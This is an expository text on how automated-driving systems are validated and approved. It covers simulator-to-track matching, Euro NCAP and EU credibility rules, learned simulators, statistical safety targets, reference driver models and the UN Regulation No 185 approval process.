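Supervised driving on public roads adds real pedestrians and situations that nobody planned. But engineers cannot ask someone to step out in front of the car, so they may wait a long time for it to happen. When someone does, the safety driver will probably brake, and the engineers don't learn whether the car would have stopped by itself. They can load the recording into a closed-loop simulator and rerun the scene without the driver's braking, but the answer then depends again on the simulator's accuracy.

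### Matching a simulator to the track

To validate a simulator, engineers run the same tests on a track and in simulation. They first drive a car towards a dummy and record the car's position, speed and braking. They then run the simulation from the measured starting values rather than the planned ones, for example at 49.6 km/h instead of 50. They compare the two runs and check whether the differences are within limits they set beforehand.

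Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) gives a detailed example for driver assistance systems. A manufacturer first compares simulated and physical tests itself, using the corners of the test grid and a few cells in between. It then submits simulated predictions, and Euro NCAP picks random cells to test on a track. For scenarios in which someone crosses the road, the provisional limits are:

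| Quantity | Allowed difference between track and simulation |
|---|---|
| Time to collision when automatic braking starts | ±0.25 s |
| Time to collision when the car warns the driver | ±0.5 s |
| Impact speed | ±1 m/s |
| Shape of the braking curve | A similarity score of at least 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match |

The limit on braking time would be too loose by itself. If the real car in the van scenario started to slow down 0.25 seconds later than in the simulation, it would hit the pedestrian at 12 km/h instead of stopping 2.8 metres short. The limit on impact speed would catch this error, because 12 km/h (3.3 m/s) exceeds it. But a simulation in which the car stops in time would still pass that limit if the real car hit someone at 3 km/h.

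The similarity score does not measure errors in timing, because Euro NCAP first shifts the simulated curve so that braking starts at the same moment as on the track. In the extended range, a set of additional tests, the score is the only criterion, so a simulator could qualify there even if its car brakes too early.

At least 75% of Euro NCAP's track tests in a group of scenarios must agree with the simulation. If the simulator is wrong in 40% of cells and Euro NCAP tests eight at random, the simulator still has about a 32% chance of passing. A manufacturer that fails may simulate again, which is reasonable if it has found a mistake. But the second comparison should use new cells, because the manufacturer could otherwise tune the model to the old ones.

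Matched tests support conclusions only about similar conditions. On a wet road that limits braking to 6 m/s², the car in the van scenario would hit the pedestrian at about 14 km/h, but engineers who had validated their simulator only on dry asphalt could not assume that it would predict this correctly. Engineers therefore have to state the speeds, road surfaces, light and weather for which their results hold. Testers can easily move outside these limits. Under Euro NCAP's procedure, for example, manufacturers use tests with an adult in plain view to qualify their simulators for crossing pedestrians, and compare runs with the hidden child only "for monitoring purposes".

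### The gap in learned perception

Euro NCAP allows simulations to assume "perfect perception", meaning that the simulated car registers every object with certainty once the object is within the sensors' ideal field of view and the sensors would have had time to classify it. Such a simulation can check when a car brakes for a pedestrian it has recognised, but it leaves out the errors of a learned detector. For the robustness of perception, the 2026 protocol accepts predictions from field data but not from virtual tests.

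To include the detector, engineers have to compare its output on real and simulated images of the same run. The European Commission lists detection rate as a possible measure, but equal rates can be misleading. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 50 of 1,000 track images and in 50 of the 1,000 matching simulated images, a miss rate of 5% in both. If only ten of the misses occur in matching pairs of images, the simulator has failed to reproduce 40 of the 50 real misses.

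The errors missing from simulation may have a common cause. If the simulator makes dark clothing slightly too bright, the detector may find people in simulation whom it would miss on a real road at dusk. Engineers would then see too few of the long runs of missed detections that delay braking. A useful comparison of simulated and real tests therefore includes when the detector first finds the pedestrian and how long it loses them afterwards, with separate results for different clothes and lighting.

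Simulated images can also be harder for a detector than real ones. A detector trained on photographs may fail on flat, artificial textures that never appear on a road. This error is less dangerous, but engineers may spend weeks fixing a weakness that exists only in the simulator.

### The EU credibility assessment

Annex III, Part 4 of the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems sets out a credibility assessment, which is a check that a simulation is accurate enough for the conclusion drawn from it. The assessment covers five properties:

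| Property | What the manufacturer examines | In the van scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulator can do, and the risks of using it | The van blocks the camera's view, but the simulator does not model dirt on the lens |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data | The simulated and real cars stop at nearly the same point |
| Correctness | Whether its data and algorithms are sound and robust | The pedestrian cannot walk through the van |
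| Usability | What training and experience its users need | The test team knows that the results do not apply to wet roads |
| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits the ODD and the system | The simulated streets resemble those where the car will drive |

The manufacturer must store every version of the simulation software used to produce certification data, and link each result to the version that produced it. It must also document the measurements behind its models and how it adjusted the models to fit them. If the simulator randomly varies when a pedestrian steps out, the manufacturer must describe how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly.

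The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) says in its guidance that a model cannot be more accurate than the measurements behind it. If the track's instruments locate the dummy only to within 20 centimetres, engineers cannot show that the simulated position is accurate to 5 centimetres.

Verification checks whether the software implements its mathematical models correctly, which includes estimating numerical errors. A simulator that updates ten times a second moves the car 1.4 metres at a time, which is half the margin in the van scenario. At a hundred updates a second, each step is 14 centimetres. Engineers also change the inputs slightly to see which ones matter most. In this scenario, another 0.1 seconds of delay uses up 1.4 metres of the margin, while a loss of 0.5 m/s² in braking uses up 0.8 metres, so they need to measure the delay precisely.

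Validation then compares the simulation with the real world. The regulation allows manufacturers to validate single parts (such as the camera or brake model), combinations of parts, or the whole simulated system. Checking each part alone could miss a delay in the connection between them. The authority reviews the manufacturer's documents and may carry out its own physical tests.

Finally, the manufacturer estimates how uncertainty in the inputs and models affects the result. If the delay is between 0.25 and 0.35 seconds and braking is between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s², the car stops between 1.3 and 4.2 metres short of the pedestrian. Better measurements can narrow that range but cannot remove the natural variation in when and how fast people step out. The manufacturer must add safety margins that reflect the remaining uncertainty.

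The regulation sets no numerical tolerance for the match between simulation and reality. Manufacturers have to justify their own, and the effort required of them depends on how badly an error could hurt someone and how much the simulation influences the system. The JRC argues that simulators vary too much for common thresholds to be meaningful. It also considers validation insufficient by itself, because the tests cover a limited range and real data are hard to obtain.

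JRC suggests grading parts of the assessment from 0 to 4, on scales adapted from NASA. For staff qualifications, for example, an engineering or science degree earns level 1, and extensive experience of the recommended practices for that particular simulator earns level 4. Good staff and records make errors easier to find, but a manufacturer could score highly on both and still have a simulator in which its detector behaves unrealistically. An authority should therefore not let these grades make up for a weak comparison with real data.

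### What the UN rules keep and change

The UN prepared two new sets of rules for automated driving systems in 2026, Regulation No 185 and Global Technical Regulation No 26. According to a UN notice (2026), Regulation No 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE)'s proposal for a global regulation, *ADS* (2026), requires a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing. Law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that, under the draft, manufacturers must use credible simulation tools and understand their limitations. Authorities would judge whether the test environments are suitable and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. An amendment submitted to UNECE in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope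 and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

The main change is that less depends on prescribed tests. UNECE records that Japan's co-chair of the working group explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks. The accompanying guidance document, still a draft in May 2026, explains how to assess simulations but adds no obligations.

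GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal that would also let an authority use simulation for its own confirmatory tests, within the scope and capability of the simulator. The EU's 2022 text does not allow approval to rest on simulation alone, and it requires the authority to conduct or witness certain physical tests. The EU approach protects better against errors that the manufacturer and the authority would both miss because they use the same simulator.

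Many details are still open. At a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing in vehicle rules generally, most participants wanted to build on the text for automated driving. The participants had yet to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, according to UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). In October, the European Commission gave the working group a list of testing and credibility items for the second phase of its work.

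### Simulators that learn from recordings

Artists and programmers build the streets and people in conventional simulators by hand. Learned simulators derive their scenes from recordings, which can make the images much closer to real camera images.

In neural reconstruction, a network learns the shape and appearance of a recorded street and produces images of it from new positions. Engineers can then have the test car brake earlier than the recording car did and still give the detector realistic images. The reconstruction is most reliable near the original route. If the test car swerves around a van whose far side was never recorded, the network has to generate that side without any images of it.

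A world model predicts what will happen next, often as video, given the car's actions. Engineers can use it to generate a scene with a pedestrian behind a van on a rainy night without having recorded one. They gain variety as well as realism, but the model may generate events that could not happen. The van might change shape between images, or a pedestrian might appear from nowhere two metres ahead of the car, in which case a crash would not show whether the car drives safely.

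A simulator error that hides a crash is more dangerous than one that produces a false crash, because engineers are less likely to investigate a successful run. If a simulated pedestrian disappears just before impact, for example, the software will record a success. Learned simulators can also share the weaknesses of the detectors they test. If wheelchair users are rare in the recordings used to train both, the simulator may seldom produce one, and the tests will not reveal that the detector is poor at recognising them.

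The EU's checks are harder to apply to a simulator that uses a world model, because engineers have no exact solution against which to check the next image of a street, as they do for a braking formula. They can still record the model's version, prompt and random seed to repeat a run, and they can compare generated images with real ones. But a comparison on ordinary streets does not validate the rare scenes they wanted the world model to generate.

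### Counting only valid evidence

*WM-Cov*, published in August 2026, proposes a way to keep invented scenes out of the evidence. It treats a test as a family of possible runs, because a world model may produce a different sequence each time and for each driving system. Testers record what they asked for, what the simulator produced and which results are valid. They assign each run one of six labels:

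| Label | Example in the van scenario |
|---|---|
| Valid safe case | The car stops with plenty of room |
| Valid safety-critical case | The car stops just in time |
| Valid failure | The pedestrian is visible early enough, but the car brakes too late |
| Duplicate failure | The same crash happens again with a van of another colour |
| Invalid scenario | The pedestrian walks through the van |
| Artefact failure | A shadow turns into a pedestrian, and the car hits them |

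The method then calculates three kinds of coverage:

requested conditions realised = requested conditions that occurred / all requested conditions

realised conditions validated = conditions with valid evidence / all conditions that occurred

valid coverage = requested conditions with valid evidence / all requested conditions

Suppose testers request ten combinations of light, weather and speed. The simulator produces eight of them (80%) and no others. Six of those eight yield valid evidence, which is 75% of the combinations produced and 60% of those requested. A tester who counted prompts would have reported 100% coverage.

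The paper tried the method on DriveArena, a closed-loop simulator that uses a world model to generate camera images. The 360 requests covered two driving systems, two run lengths and six prompts. The simulator fully produced 304 of the requested tests and only part of the other 56, so counting every request as a complete test would have overstated the total by 18%. In another 80 requests on different sections of road, it fully produced 74. These numbers measure whether the simulator delivered the requested tests, and do not show how closely a detector's errors on simulated images match its errors on a real street.

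*WM-Cov* also includes a rule for when to stop testing. Testing may end when recent runs have added little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, the uncertainty about the failure rate is small, the share of artefacts is low, and every required condition has evidence. Testers set all the limits themselves.

A rule that ends testing when new failures stop appearing can end it too early if the simulator produces less variety than real traffic. For example, if a world model can produce only three ways for a pedestrian to step out from behind a van, new failures will soon stop appearing, although real pedestrians step out in many other ways. The failure rate also depends on how often the model produces each situation. Testers could compare the generated runs with recorded traffic before they rely on the failure rate or the count of new failures.

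The method also depends on correct labels, which may come from people or from automatic rules. A rule can easily reject a pedestrian who walks through a van, but it may miss one whose coat is unrealistically bright. As a check, engineers can recreate a sample of failures and safe runs on a test track, with a dummy and a parked van. If the real car stops where the simulated one crashed, or the reverse, they should re-examine the other runs of that kind before counting them.

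## Acceptance criteria: how safe is safe enough

A trustworthy test result shows how a car behaved, but whether that behaviour is safe enough depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes global acceptance criteria, which limit a vehicle's overall risk, from scenario-based criteria, which apply to particular situations. For example, a global criterion might set a limit of one death in ten million hours, while a scenario-based criterion might require the car to avoid a pedestrian in clear view.

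Manufacturers need both scenario tests and a global limit on risk. Suppose a car meets one pedestrian an hour who depends on it to brake, and it fails to brake for one in 10,000 of them. If it does equally well with dummies, it has a 99.6% chance of passing all 36 runs of Euro NCAP's test with a child behind parked vehicles. Yet if one in ten of its collisions is fatal, it will kill someone every 100,000 hours on average. A global limit rules out this car, but another car could meet the limit and still always fail in a rare situation, such as encountering a wheelchair user on an unlit road.

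### One death in ten million hours

In a footnote to its 2022 regulation, the European Commission suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation for bringing automated vehicles to market. It derived this indicative limit from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run 16 hours a day operates for 5.84 million hours a year. At the suggested limit, the fleet would average one death about every 21 months.

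If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To have 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, testers need enough hours that a fleet at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ = 3/10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

The fleet would need just over five years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or eight years.

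Systems that are safer than required can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the permitted death rate has a 22% chance of driving 30 million hours without a death, and a fleet with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

The figure of 10⁻⁷ is an example, and manufacturers may choose another. The JRC's guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), suggests comparing each service with its human-driven counterpart, such as robotaxis with taxis and shuttles with buses. It also notes that the accident data behind the figure do not separate careful drivers from the rest.

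According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the Commission sets its limit in deaths per hour to avoid the influence of speed. But an hourly limit allows slow vehicles more deaths per kilometre. A shuttle averaging 15 km/h could have 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres, while a truck averaging 80 km/h could have only 1.25.

### RAND's 275 million miles

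Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, made the same kind of calculation in miles. They started from the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and used the formula

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R),

where n is the number of miles without a death, C is the confidence and R is the probability of driving one mile without a death. For C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

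At 25 mph, the EU's 30 million hours equal 750 million miles. The EU figure is therefore more than twice as strict as the US average, but would be less strict for a slower vehicle.

A record without any deaths is the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to answer harder questions:

| What the fleet has to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
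|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. A large commercial fleet can eventually drive far enough to provide this evidence, but by then the public is already sharing the road with it.

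### Software changes and ways to shorten the count

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, as the researcher Lorenzo Strigini explains in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). If the fleet of 1,000 vehicles receives new software every three months, each version runs for 1.46 million hours. If there are no deaths in that time, this shows only that the rate is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 20 times the EU figure. Adding up the hours of all versions would assume that no update made the car more dangerous.

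*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites research on using evidence from before a change to predict reliability afterwards. That research starts from prior confidence that the software is free of faults, which is hard to justify for a pedestrian detector because it will always miss some people.

Testers can reduce the amount of driving needed by counting less severe events, as RAND's figures for injuries and crashes show. This works only if crashes of automated cars are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers. If an automated car avoids most parking bumps but still fails to detect pedestrians at night, its average crash may be twice as deadly as a human driver's, so it could have half as many crashes and still kill as many people.

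Crash figures for human drivers are also incomplete. Kalra and Paddock estimate the true crash rate at about 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate of 190. A fleet that recorded every crash, however minor, would therefore look about twice as dangerous as human drivers when compared with the reported rate, even if it drove exactly like them.

Another approach takes earlier evidence into account. In classical statistics, 95% confidence means that a car with an unacceptable death rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a good record. In Bayesian statistics, it means a 95% probability that the rate is acceptable, given the record and what the assessor knew before. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior knowledge they can justify and the calculation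 assumes the worst case that fits it.

Suppose design checks and simulation make an assessor 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tenth of the EU figure. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ with 90% probability and just above 10⁻⁷ with 10% probability. After T hours without a death, the odds that the car is acceptable are

9 × e^(0.00000009 × T) to 1.

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after 8.3 million hours, which the fleet could drive in 17 months instead of five years. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need about 33 million hours, so weak earlier evidence saves no time.

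*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims. The 90% figure is difficult to justify because it has to come from simulations and component tests that have their own weaknesses.

Simulation can also supply some of the missing driving. Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the remaining risk:

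- Engineers simulate many scenarios and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs in traffic.
- They run one version of the software through complete recordings of past trips. They can repeat this after an update, so old kilometres keep some of their value.
- They split a dangerous failure into several independent ones and test each separately.

The third method can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its lidar both miss them, and each misses one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss one person in a million. Engineers can support each sensor's rate by testing it on about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take three million. But heavy rain can affect both sensors, so their misses may not be independent. If the lidar misses 1% of the people the camera misses,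 the combined rate is ten times higher.

### Reference drivers

Scenario-based criteria need a way to decide which crashes a car should have avoided. UN Regulation No 157 requires a motorway lane-keeping system to do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Engineers represent this driver with a computer model, called a reference driver, and run it in the same simulated scenario as the ADS. If the model avoids the crash, they count it as preventable and expect the ADS to avoid it too.

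The regulation contains two such models. In the reaction-time model, the simulated driver notices a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and the car takes another 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 7.6 m/s².

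The fuzzy model predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the threat, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent. Because it starts braking before a crash is imminent, fewer crashes count as unpreventable, according to the JRC's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. From a US study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers, they reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in and the driver braked in time. They then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

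| | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Timing compared with the real driver | Later in 27 events; median difference 0.5 s later | Earlier in 28 events; median difference 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without any braking, 24 of the events would have ended in a crash. The reaction-time model crashed in three of these, all with a car that moved sideways quickly. Its fixed delay probably explains these crashes. During the 1.15 seconds before the model can brake, a car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s moves 0.6 metres. At 1.5 m/s it moves 1.7 metres, and its centre has crossed into the lane. The fuzzy model instead braked too readily, once for a car two lanes away.

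The human drivers had a perfect record partly because the researchers studied only near-crashes, but this selection probably had little effect, since only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that the group was unusually careful. This makes the reaction-time model's later braking more worrying, because a manufacturer could use the model to classify a crash as unpreventable when an ordinary attentive driver would have avoided it. The fuzzy model might set a standard that no human could meet. Both conclusions rest on a small sample of one type of conflict.

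The robotaxi company Waymo uses its own reference driver, NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. NIEON's reaction time varies, and is shorter when the other road user's behaviour quickly becomes surprising. This addresses the main weakness of the reaction-time model. In simulations of fatal Arizona crashes that Waymo reported in 2022, NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's ADS prevented 75% and reduced that risk by 93%. Waymo developed both the benchmark and the system it tested, so independent replication would be stronger evidence.

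### The EU limit for cut-ins

The European Commission uses a formula instead of a simulated driver. If another road user cuts in, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the closing speed, β the car's maximum deceleration, ρ the time until it starts emergency braking, and τ the time its brakes take to reach full force. The brakes work at about half strength while they build up, so this phase costs about half of τ. At a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s, the limit is

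16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds.

The Commission assumes gentler braking for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, who could fall:

| Closing speed | Limit for most vehicles | Limit with standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

The concrete cut-in derived from Hungar's slides had a closing speed of 4 m/s and a time to collision of 1.25 seconds. The limit at that speed is 0.58 seconds, so the ADS would have to avoid the crash.

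The formula leaves little time for a learned detector. At ten frames a second, as in SMIRK, 0.1 seconds is one frame. If the detector misses the other car in the next two frames, braking starts 0.2 seconds late. At a closing speed of 60 km/h and a time to collision of 1.64 seconds, the cars would then collide at 23 km/h.

Closer cut-ins fall outside the limit. At the same closing speed and a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² would hit the other vehicle at 19 km/h. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² could avoid the crash, but the formula does not require it to. The limit also does not apply if the other road user was visible for less than 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

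The formula also leaves out what a careful driver does earlier, such as easing off when a neighbouring car starts to drift, as well as steering and the risk that a following car will hit the braking vehicle from behind. It does not account for weather either, although the Commission requires compliance in all conditions. On a slippery road where a car can brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 2.33 seconds at a closing speed of 60 km/h, so it could not meet the limit of 1.64 seconds by braking alone.

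For automated valet parking, the European Commission replaced the formula in March 2026 with a requirement to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in the vehicle's path as it moves forward or backward. Avoiding every collision is more realistic at parking speeds, but not always possible. At 10 km/h, a car with the braking values above needs 1.3 metres to stop, and a child could step out closer than that. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, warn that rules that treat safety as absolute can leave developers unsure what the law requires.

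### Rival principles

These numbers reflect different views of what makes a risk acceptable. One view is that an automated vehicle should be safer than the average driver, which engineers call a positive risk balance. The best argument for this is the number of lives it would save. If all US traffic in 2013 had been 20% safer, about 6,500 fewer people would have died. If such a system were held back until it was much better, more people would die in the meantime.

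The average death rate, however, includes crashes involving drunk drivers. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal US crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. Without those crashes, the rate would have been roughly 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. A system 20% better than average would have a rate of 0.87 and could make a sober driver's journey more dangerous. The comparison is rough, because some of those crashes would have happened without alcohol.

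This is the main reason to demand the standard of a careful driver instead. Gardner (2026), of the law firm Shoosmiths, describes that standard as a central principle of the new UN global regulation. It also suits individual scenarios, because an engineer or a court can ask what a careful driver would have done. But nobody has a reliable measure of a careful driver, and the two models in Regulation No 157 differ by more than a second in many cut-ins.

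"No unreasonable risk" is a broader principle. It can cover dangers with no human equivalent, such as a cyberattack on a whole fleet, and it lets developers balance safety against mobility. Nolte and colleagues note that an overly cautious vehicle is of little use. The principle's weakness is that "unreasonable" can mean different things. The benchmark in Regulation No 157 is a competently and carefully driven vehicle, whereas in the EU regulation it is a manually driven vehicle in a similar service.

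*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes that ISO 21448 also lists the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this principle, a manufacturer whose system is already safer than human drivers must still fix a weakness if the fix is cheap.

Rail engineers use a principle known by its French abbreviation, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be "globally" at least as good as the existing one. Its advantages are that the benchmark is a real service with accident records and that overall safety cannot decline from one generation to the next. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists it as an option for automated driving. GAMAB is harder to apply where there is no comparable service. Because the comparison is global, a gain for passengers can also make up for a loss to pedestrians.

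Some people therefore argue that automated vehicles should not make any group of road users worse off. Passengers choose to ride in an automated taxi and benefit from it, but pedestrians who cross in front of it neither choose the risk nor benefit from the ride. EU law partly addresses this. When an ADS cannot avoid endangering someone, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or put people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside. But these rules apply to emergency decisions and do not limit how many pedestrians a fleet kills in a year.

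### One system under five tests

Whether a robotaxi counts as safe enough can depend on which principle is applied. Suppose one protects its passengers very well but is often slow to detect pedestrians at night. Per billion hours, 15 people die inside vehicles and 55 outside, for a total of 70. With average drivers on the same streets, 50 people die inside and 40 outside, for a total of 90.

| Test | Deaths allowed per billion hours | Robotaxi | Result |
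|---|---|---|---|
| EU indicative figure | 100 | 70 | Pass |
| Average driver | 90 | 70 | Pass |
| Existing taxi service | 80 | 70 | Pass |
| Careful driver | 60 | 70 | Fail |
| People outside the vehicle no worse off | 40 | 55 | Fail |

Its risk would be reasonable under the EU definition, because it is safer than the taxis it replaces, but unreasonable under the definition in Regulation No 157. It could also pass every cut-in test, because its weakness involves pedestrians.

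Nobody would know these death rates when the robotaxi entered service. The stricter tests also need more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 40 people outside the vehicle die per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 would have to drive 75 million hours without such a death, which would take about 13 years. It would take even longer for a smaller group, such as wheelchair users. An authority that wants to protect each group therefore has to rely on separate scenario tests for each one, by day and at night, and on near misses and minor injuries once the vehicles are in service.

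## Approval of automated road vehicles before they enter service

In the EU and Japan, an authority checks that a vehicle meets the acceptance criteria before it goes on sale. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for two parallel texts on automated driving systems, Regulation No 185 and Global Technical Regulation No 26, which cover both arrangements.

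### What the vote changed in law

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) compares the two treaties behind these texts. Regulation No 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's type approvals, so a car approved in one country can go on sale in another without a second approval. The Global Technical Regulation comes under a 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. It is a shared technical standard, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

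Regulation No 185 will enter into force in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object during the six-month period that began on 30 July 2026. According to the UN notice, it would not apply from that date in a country that had objected or asked for more time.

Press reports have given different dates for the rules' entry into force. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put it roughly one month away, which is not possible for Regulation No 185 under the treaty procedure. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, which fits the procedure.

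The Global Technical Regulation has no such objection period. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the forum's vote establishes a global regulation. Each party should then start the process of adopting all or part of it, or explain in writing why it cannot. Sandhu and colleagues expected the Global Technical Regulation to enter into force about a month after formal notification, but a manufacturer has no new duties under it until a country changes its own rules.

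At the same meeting, the forum amended about 90 older vehicle regulations. Many of them were written on the assumption that every vehicle has a driver with a steering wheel and pedals.

### An application, step by step

Suppose a company wants approval under Regulation No 185 for a robotaxi that drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h, day and night, but not in snow. The company applies to one country's approval authority and describes this operational design domain (ODD), including the roads, speed limits, weather, light and other road users. The robotaxi's software must not keep learning in the vehicle in a way that changes how it drives, so the authority assesses a fixed version.

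The authority audits the company's safety management system to examine how the company finds and controls hazards, from development until the last vehicle leaves service. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release, or how a passenger's complaint reaches the engineers. The company's duties extend to its suppliers, so it also has to know when its camera supplier changes a part.

Auditors can more easily check that a process exists than that it works. In July 2026, GlobalAutoRegs listed a proposal to remove from the draft guidance an expectation that companies develop their staff's competence through structured training. Auditors would instead check whether a company has training plans and keeps them up to date. Different auditors would probably reach the same answer more often, but a company could pass this check and still have staff who do not understand the limits of their simulator.

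**Review of the safety case.** The company argues that the robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The regulation does not give a single model of such a driver, so the company has to explain how it applied the idea. It will support each claim in its argument, such as "the vehicle stops for any pedestrian in clear view at up to 50 km/h, by day and night", with test results.

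The assessors also judge whether the tests cover the operational design domain. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs suggests measuring this coverage by operating conditions, the driving skills the system needs, type of scenario and traffic rule. According to a footnote, none of these measures is enough alone. The drafters also removed references to statistical methods for choosing how many people take part in tests of the system's fallback response. Instead, the manufacturer explains why it chose that number.

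The authority decides whether the test environments, which include simulators, tracks and road tests, can support the company's conclusions. People who test the car's controls should resemble its future users, and the guidance warns against using only engineers. A laboratory may use ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing competence, to show that its measurements are reliable, but it does not need to be accredited.

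**Confirmatory tests.** The authority then tests some of the claims itself, using scenarios chosen from the system description and the safety case. If the safety case relies on images with few road workers, a good test would be to move a dummy in reflective clothing across the track at dusk. The authority can also test at the edge of the ODD or outside it. If it starts to snow, the robotaxi should detect this and reach a safe stop, which the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition.

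If the car collides with something during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the automated driving system (ADS) contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show before approval that the final version corrects the problem.

These tests are too few to measure how often the car fails. If it passes 20 independent tests of the same kind, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, because

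(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

An assessor learns more by choosing tests that the car should pass according to the safety case, but would fail if the safety case were weak. A single failure then casts doubt on the safety case as well as on the car.

The authority grants or refuses the approval, and the duties to monitor and report begin when the vehicle enters service. A country that applies the Global Technical Regulation may have no authority that grants approvals, so the drafters proposed replacing "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph of that text.

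### Why the rules set no pass marks

The UN requirements for driving are general. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", as Sidley quotes it. Neither text sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians or a list of speeds at which every vehicle must stop for a dummy.

A single list of tests would suit Regulation No 185 poorly because the regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. A campus shuttle at 20 km/h and a motorway truck would need almost entirely different tests. Manufacturers might also tune their systems to a published list, and the list would become outdated as designs changed. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, whose department proposed some of the guidance, praises the regulation's approach as neutral about technology and use.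 He expects it to spare developers from differing national rules.

The amount of testing required is another reason for this approach. RAND calculated that a comparison with human drivers' fatality rate would take 275 million miles of driving. No authority could drive that far, and 20 runs on a track provide little evidence about rare failures. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the manufacturer, so the authority needs a way to judge how the manufacturer produced it.

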